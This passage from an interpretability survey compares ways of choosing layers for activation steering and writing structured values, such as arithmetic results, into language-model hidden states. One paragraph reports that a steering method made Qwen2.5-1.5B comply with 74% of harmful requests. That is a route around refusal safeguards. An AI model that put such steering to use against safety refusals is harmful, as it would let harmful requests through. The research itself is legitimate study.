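the best increase plus the best decrease. Raj first tried strengths of +1 and −1 at every layer, then eight strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. For a 32-layer model, this comes to about 120 runs through the validation questions for each behaviour.

The chosen layers fell within a narrow range in each model. They were 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, which all have 32 layers, and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. As a share of depth, that is 35% to 52% for the first three models and 63% to 70% for Qwen, so a fixed fraction would not have suited all four. The average gain was almost the same on new questions (0.124) as on those used to choose the layers (0.125).

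A sweep finds the best layer only for the effect it measures. Raj limited the steering strength so that accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by no more than about 3 percentage points, but accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 points. When the models had to write free text instead of choosing between two answers, steering worked as intended in both directions only for flattery.

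### Scores computed before any steering

Geometric scores are meant to choose a layer with less computation than a sweep. They use the difference, at each layer, between the states of paired examples, one with the desired behaviour and one without. The average of these differences is the usual steering vector.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, score a layer by how well the differences agree. They measure this at the prompt boundary, the last token before the model starts to answer. With N differences, each scaled to a vector u_i of length 1, the alignment is the average cosine between all pairs:

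A(l) = 2/(N(N−1)) · Σ_{i<j} u_i · u_j = (‖Σ u_i‖² − N) / (N(N−1)).

The score is 1 if all the differences point the same way and close to 0 if they point in random directions. The second form is quick to compute because it only requires adding up the N vectors. Robertson and colleagues used 500 differences for each of 20 traits, such as apathy or a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking.

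They use the score to shortlist layers. An automatic search then tries combinations of layer and strength, and another language model grades the resulting text. Across three models, limiting the search to the 15 best-aligned layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score found, from 13.7 to 8.2. The final quality hardly changed on average, but it dropped noticeably in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and trait, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. The saving was largest in Llama 3.3 70B, where the shortlist excludes 65 of 80 layers, compared with 11 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Alignment is thus good at ruling out unpromising layers, which is easier than finding the best one.

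*TopoSteer*, a method from Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, rewards nearly the opposite property. It treats the differences as points in space and scores the layer by the length of their minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all:

s(l) = Σ_{e in tree} length(e).

For points at 1, 2 and 4 on a line, the tree has length 1 + 2 = 3. Moving all three points by 10 leaves the score at 3, and doubling the distances between them makes it 6. The score is therefore higher when the differences vary more, and their average affects it only through an initial rescaling of the states. This is odd, because the method then adds that average to the model. Finding the tree for N pairs takes on the order of N²d operations per layer, where d is the number of values in each state. With 700 pairs and d = 4,096, that is roughly a billion multiplications,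 fewer than an 8B model needs to process one token.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. They compared it with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that rewards layers where the two groups of examples are well separated and the differences agree. The main version of *TopoSteer* did better in seven of 15 combinations of model and number of layers, worse in seven and equally well in one. A second version, which first scales every difference to the same length, won ten, lost four and tied one. The best number of layers varied, as the second version's average probabilities of the desired answer show:

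| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 81.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 71.8% | 77.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 83.6% |

Adding a second layer helped in four models, and adding a third helped in only one. These gains may come partly from a stronger intervention overall, because each extra layer received its own full-size vector. The choice of layers can also matter less when more are used. On Llama 8B, three layers picked at random gave 85.8%, better than the second version's three layers.

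The largest gains were on Qwen 3B. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%, while the second version chose layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and reached 84.9%. An edit that close to the output can favour "Yes" or "No" almost directly, so these gains probably have little to do with computation in later layers.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a simpler test. They project the average state of each group onto a common direction d and steer at every layer where the two results have opposite signs:

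(μ₊ · d)(μ₋ · d) < 0.

This needs only one pass per example and two dot products per layer. But the sign depends on where zero lies, so averages of 1 and 9 fail the test even though they are as far apart as −4 and 4, which pass. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method made the model comply with 74% of harmful requests, compared with 39% for the better of two earlier rotation methods. However, Dang and Ngo also changed the rotation to preserve the length of the state, so this comparison doesn't show how much the choice of layers contributed.

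### Choosing a layer for one step of a calculation

Suppose a researcher wants to change the sum in "six months after August" from 14 to 15, so that Llama 3.1 8B converts the 15 to a month and answers March. Several of the rules could lead to the wrong layer. A linear probe might find 14 before the model has added anything, and a researcher who relied on it would write the 15 too early. Relying on the logit lens would mean writing it too late. Billa found that the lens was most accurate at layer 29 on plain arithmetic in this model, but in a month question the ring of months has appeared by about layer 25, so a 15 written at layer 29 would probably come after the conversion.

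A behavioural sweep would have a different problem. Suppose the researcher averaged the states behind each answer and scored layers by how often the model said "March". The sweep would favour the last third of the network, where Haim and McNamee's edits to the answer worked. It would find layers where the month can be set, but it wouldn't test the second step. The geometric scores have the same weakness. Questions with sums of 14 and 15 also have different answers, February and March, so the differences between their states could agree just as well after the conversion as before it.

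Interchange intervention accuracy comes closest to what the researcher needs, but patching between month questions doesn't show whether the patched subspace holds the sum or the month. A sweep could instead patch from month questions into plain addition problems, as Feucht and colleagues do, and look for the layers where the model answers "15" rather than "March". This takes more work than the geometric scores because the researcher must learn a subspace at each site and find a second task that uses the same intermediate value.

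## Writing structured information at several depths

A researcher who can't tell which layer is right could write at several. For 842² mod 910, they might write the answer, 74, at two layers in case the model overrides the first copy, or write the square, 708,964, at one layer and 74 at a higher one. A number of methods already read or write at many depths. Most of them work well, but showing that they need all those depths requires running the same method at one layer with everything else equal.

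### A formula for every layer of GPT-OSS

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) edited more layers at once than anyone else discussed here. They worked mainly with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and tested whether it stores structured information as tensor product representations (TPRs). A TPR describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as digits, each paired with a role, such as "first number". It binds a filler to its role by multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, then adds together the resulting tables of products for all the pairs.

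For example, we could encode the problem 3 − 8 with the vectors (1, 2) for 3, (3, 1) for 8, (1, 0) for "first number" and (0, 1) for "second number". The table for 3 then has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the table for 8 has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1), so their sum has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). For 8 − 3, the sum would have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Adding the vectors for 3 and 8 without roles would give (4, 3) for both problems, and the order would be lost.

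A matrix W and a constant vector b then turn the table into a vector of the size the model uses:

h ≈ W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where f_i is a filler, r_i is its role and ⊗ stands for the table of products. The VSA vectors that Dhanraj and Eliasmith use are a special case, because each entry of a circular convolution is a sum of certain entries in this table. As McCoy and colleagues point out, the same holds for all the major kinds of VSA, so a good fit doesn't reveal which kind of binding a model uses.

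They fitted one such formula to each of the model's 25 layers by minimising the squared distance to the real states. They assumed that each token's state contained that token and all the earlier ones in the problem. All layers used the same list of fillers and roles, and only the learned numbers differed. They then replaced the problem's states at every token and layer with the formulas' output, but left the instructions and solved examples before the problem unchanged.

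GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the six tasks, with the largest drop in arithmetic. The tasks included logic puzzles, short Python programs and arithmetic of the form a + b × c or a × b + c, with whole numbers from −9 to 9.

This result also suggests where the model calculates. Each term in the formula depends on only one digit, so the sum of the terms can't contain the exact product of two digits. At most it can contain a rough estimate, like the linear formula that accounts for 88% of the variation in such products. The replacement covered even the formatting markers between the problem and the answer. GPT-OSS must therefore work out the exact product at the positions it adds while writing its answer, where the states were not replaced. This fits the evidence from Llama that most of the arithmetic happens at the last position. It also means that the replacement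 states gave the model inputs rather than intermediate values.

### Changing a 3 to an 8

The formula makes it possible to edit one element of a problem. In −2 + 3 × −4, the researcher subtracts the term for 3 from the model's own state and adds the term for 8 in the same role:

h̃ = h − W(f_3 ⊗ r) + W(f_8 ⊗ r).

The answer should change from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time, as did edits that swapped two numbers in an expression. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 trials of each, and the average accuracy was 90.3%.

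Under their hypothesis, the states of all later tokens also contain the 3, so they edited those too, at every layer. By a rough count, they edited more than 200 vectors to change one digit. Every edit makes the same change, from 3 to 8, in the encoding its layer uses. Because the 3 is an input to the computation, GPT-OSS then redoes both the multiplication and the addition, much as it would if someone had typed an 8. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether anyone can change the product, −12, and have the model add −2 to the new value.

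The result also doesn't show that editing one layer would fail, since the edits go everywhere the theory requires them. McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the states at the changed token's own position, without restricting the layers. This worked almost as well as the full edit when they changed a filler, so the copies of a digit at later positions seem to matter little. It worked much worse when they changed a role, for example by moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject.

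There is some reason to expect that editing the 3 at a single low layer would be enough. If the edited states at that layer were exactly those for −2 + 8 × −4, every layer above would compute from them, which would guarantee the new answer. But the edited states are only approximately right, and the errors might grow in later layers. An edit confined to a high layer would probably fail because the position that produces the answer would already have fetched the old 3 at lower layers.

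The arithmetic results have another weakness. To test whether the formula combines fillers with roles, the researchers left some pairs out of the fitting, such as a particular word in a particular place. The formula did far better than chance on those pairs in the other five tasks, but not in arithmetic. There, the fit may amount to a separate vector for each digit in each place, which is enough to change a 3 to an 8 but is weaker evidence that the model composes numbers and positions.

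McCoy and colleagues also tested single layers in seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They took the state of the full stop after a sentence and trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the sentence from it. With sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect at all five depths they tried. On lists and longer sentences, when they used the formula to edit one word in the state, the reconstruction changed as intended nearly as often as it was correct without an edit. So one vector at one layer can hold a whole structured sentence, and a researcher can edit it there. But the newly trained transformer read the edited state, so this result doesn't show whether the language model's own upper layers would use it in the same way.

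### One variable over two or four layers

In the DAS experiments on Qwen3-8B mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues compared intervening at several layers with intervening at one. They changed an entity's type or a concept's parent class while trying to keep other facts about it intact.

They first run the source prompt and save its state at each layer in a window, then run the base prompt and apply the standard DAS patch at each of those layers, with a separate subspace for each. Each patch after the first acts on a state already changed by the patches at lower layers. All the subspaces are trained together, so one can capture information that another misses. For a fair comparison, they use 1,024 dimensions in total, either at one layer, split across two layers with 512 each, or split across four with 256 each. Each setup has about 4.2 million trained parameters. Each score below is the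 average of the rate at which the target answer changed and the rate at which other facts were preserved. The multi-task version of DAS adds training examples in which the answer should stay the same.

| Target and method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity type, DAS | 0.584 | 0.643 | 0.660 |
| Entity type, multi-task DAS | 0.592 | 0.629 | 0.666 |
| Parent class, DAS | 0.496 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
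| Parent class, multi-task DAS | 0.493 | 0.529 | 0.551 |

Editing more layers improved the score in every row, by 0.018 to 0.077. With 2,048 dimensions in total, editing four layers scored 0.033 to 0.102 better than editing one. For entity types, doubling the number of dimensions in the four-layer edit changed its score by less than 0.01, so spreading the edit across layers seems to matter more than making it larger.

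For plain DAS on entity types, the higher position of the best four-layer window can't by itself explain the gain, because the researchers tested all 36 layers individually and none beat layer 17. The smaller subspace at each layer might explain it. With the total number of dimensions held fixed, each layer's subspace shrinks from 1,024 dimensions to 256, and a smaller edit may disturb fewer other facts. The single-layer tests used only 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions, so it's unknown how well 256 dimensions would work at layer 24 alone.

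The gains also don't always have the same source. For entity types, they came from preserving other facts. For parent classes, using plain DAS on four layers instead of one changed the answer more often (a rate of 0.555, up from 0.509) but preserved slightly fewer other facts. All the results come from a single random seed, and the researchers picked the best layers and windows by the same scores that they report, so a gain of 0.018 could easily be due to chance.

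These edits write the same variable at every layer, but in a calculation the same procedure could write different variables, because each layer receives whatever the source run contained at that depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying layers 18 to 25 at the last position of a month question would transfer the sum at layer 18 and the month at layer 25. Even if this scored better than copying layer 18 alone, it wouldn't show that both are necessary, since the copied month could determine the answer without the sum.

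### Calculators connected to a language model

The systems that connect a model to an outside solver differ widely in where they read and write. In June 2024, Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues (2024), in *OccamLLM*, avoided the choice of a read layer altogether. Their system takes the current token's state h_j at every layer j of Llama 3 8B and forms a weighted sum,

Σ_j w_j h_j,

with trained weights w_j. A small network turns this sum into settings for a symbolic calculator, which determine what operation it performs. The numbers themselves come from a parser that reads the text, so the system never has to decode digits from a hidden state, which caused errors for Dhanraj and Eliasmith.

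A switch in the system chooses between the model's next token and the calculator's result, so the result goes into the text rather than into a hidden state. In the next pass, the number enters at the bottom layer like any other input. The system made no mistakes on 9,000 one-step problems. With a larger calculator that can chain up to three operations, as in 2 × 7 + 3/2, it got 98.2% of two-step problems and 96.1% of three-step problems right, compared with 57.8% and 40.2% for the unmodified model.

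The calculator did all the steps, so the number of steps did not affect how many write sites the system needed. The same is true of the Python solver for square modulo. Dugan and colleagues ran into a form of overriding even at the output, where Llama sometimes added digits to a correct result. They had to put a paragraph break after each number to stop it.

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, also read from many layers, but with a VSA. They compress the model's states across layers and train a network to translate them into a vector of 4,096 entries, each +1 or −1. In their VSA, binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so binding with the same vector a second time undoes it. From the prompt "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso", the network should produce

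(denmark ⊙ krone) + (mexico ⊙ peso),

where ⊙ is this kind of binding. Multiplying the result by the vector for "mexico" gives something close to "peso". The researchers present it as an advantage that no one has to select a layer. For the same reason, a successful reading doesn't show at what depth the model held the information. The main method only translates from states to symbols and so can't test whether the model uses them, although Bronzini and colleagues also tried a two-way version for steering.

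*TransNAR*, another system from June 2024, writes at many depths and supplies something different at each. Bounsi, Ibarz and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, combined a six-layer transformer with a graph neural network, which computes by passing messages between the nodes of a graph. They had first trained the graph network to carry out 30 standard algorithms, such as sorting and searching. It applies the same function again and again, and its state G^(t) after t rounds is a stage of the computation. The two networks run side by side. After each transformer layer, an extra attention block lets the text tokens read the graph network's state at the matching stage:

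text at layer t + 1 = F(text at layer t, G^(t)).

This approach comes closest to writing the square at one layer and the remainder at another. It scored more than 20 percentage points higher than the transformer alone in several groups of algorithms when tested on problem sizes not in the training data.

That comparison shows that the graph network helps, but not that the transformer has to read from it six times. Reading only the graph network's final state, once, might have helped as much. Two other features make the result hard to apply to a frozen language model. The transformer has only 70 million parameters and kept learning during the experiment, so its layers could adapt to whatever they received. The system also gets each problem as both text and a graph, so it never has to extract the problem from the transformer's states.

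The gated calculator in *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) is the method most similar to Dhanraj and Eliasmith's solver. It reads and writes after layer 1 of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. When the user's question ends, an attention mechanism collects the digits and the operation from all the question's tokens, and an exact calculator computes the result. The module then adds the result to the states of all the tokens that follow, using a learned gate to control the strength for each token. A one-time edit doesn't control the later tokens of an answer, and answers can span several tokens. For example, 324 × 87,332 is 28,295,568, which takes three tokens in Llama. The module therefore computes the result once and reuses it in every later pass, so that each position in a long answer receives the digits at the same layer.

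The module got 99% of multiplications right. An ordinary adapter (a small trainable network) with the same number of parameters, 17 million, and the same training data got 22%. The comparison therefore isolates what the calculator adds. Writing at one layer is evidently enough for long products if the system writes at every position of the answer. However, the experiments covered only one operation per question, so they did not test a second step inside the model.

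Dietz and Klakow tried several layers and report that early ones gave the best results, but they publish no figures for the others. Dhanraj's second encoder also did best at an early layer, layer 2. In both systems, changing where the model is read also changes where it is written to, so early layers may do better only because they are easier to read. In early layers, each token's state still consists mostly of its own digits, and an encoder that sees all the tokens can pick them out easily.

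| System | Reads from | Writes to | Signal across depths | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | Each layer | Every layer | The same input | Edits at the changed token only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two or four layers | The same layers | The same variable | One layer, equal dimensions |
| Dugan and colleagues | All layers | Output text | One result | Model without the calculator |
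| Bounsi and colleagues | A separate graph | Every layer | Successive stages | Transformer without the graph network |
| Dietz and Klakow | Layer 1 | Layer 1 | One result | Adapter of equal size; other layers, without figures |

Only Zhang and colleagues make a controlled comparison of one layer with several, and their task isn't a calculation. Bounsi and colleagues are the only ones who supply successive stages of a computation, and nobody has yet combined this with a controlled comparison of one layer with several.

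### A fair test for square modulo

Dhanraj and Eliasmith's solver would be a good basis for such a test, because the encoder and the Python functions can stay the same while the write sites change. Dhanraj's proposed decoders would all write the same answer, so a test should add a condition in which they write different values. For 842² mod 910, with two sites at the last position, the main conditions would be:

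| Condition | Lower site | Upper site |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once, low | 74 | Nothing |
| Answer once, high | Nothing | 74 |
| Answer repeated | 74 | 74 |
| Square only | 708,964 | Nothing |
| Square and answer | 708,964 | 74 |
| Wrong square and answer | 710,649 | 74 |

If repeating the answer works better than writing it once, later layers probably override a single copy. If writing the square and the answer together works better still, the model may be using the square. The last condition tests this by taking its square from 843. If the model uses the square, the wrong square should cancel the gain. If the score stays the same, the upper write sets the answer regardless of what the lower one contains.

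The first round of tests should leave out the encoder. Dietz and Klakow gave their output module the correct result during training instead of the calculator's result. Supplying the correct result here, in both training and testing, would mean that the scores count only errors in writing, not misread digits. A second round could add the encoder that reads all the tokens at layer 2, with the same trained weights in every condition.

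Matching the parameters of one decoder to those of two is hard. The original decoder is a matrix of 8.4 million numbers, but it only adds up its 30 digit vectors, so enlarging the matrix would add nothing. But a second decoder would add another 30 vectors at a different layer. A better match would let the single decoder use all 30 directions and confine each of the two decoders to 15. The single decoder would then have 122,880 trained numbers (30 vectors of 4,096 entries), and the pair would have 123,780. The test should also include a single decoder confined to 15 directions, the kind of control that is missing from the experiments with DAS.

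The strength of the edit needs matching too. A single write leaves half of the original state in place, and two leave only a quarter, apart from what the layers in between add. A higher score with two sites might then mean only that less of the question about 842 remained to interfere. To rule this out, the researcher can run the single-site condition a second time with

h̃ = 0.25h + 0.75Ds.

Picking the best-scoring layers can also favour writing at more sites, because there are more combinations to try. Thirty candidate layers offer 30 single sites but 435 pairs, and the best of 435 scores will be high partly by luck. Each condition should be tested with the same number of layer choices on one set of questions, then given its final score on another. The decoders have to be retrained for every choice, preferably with several random seeds. Even with 2,000 test questions, as in the original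 experiment, a difference of less than about three percentage points could be chance.

Even under carefully matched conditions, the square modulo test is limited because Llama 3.1 8B may never compute the square. If writing the square had no effect, that would be weak evidence about models that do work in two steps. The month questions would be a useful second test because the sum appears at layer 18 and the month by about layer 25. To see which write determines the answer, a researcher could write 15, which corresponds to March, just after the layer 18 MLP, and then write February at layer 25.

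A question that asks only for a month can't require both writes, but one that also asks for the year might. Eighteen months after August 2026 is February 2028, and the sum is 8 + 18 = 26. Six months after August 2026 is February 2027, and the sum is 14. Writing "February" near the top of the network therefore doesn't specify the year. Writing 26 at layer 18 could determine both the month and the year if the model takes the year from the same sum, but Llama usually gets the month wrong for sums that large. Writing both 26 for the year and "February" for the month should do better than either write alone.
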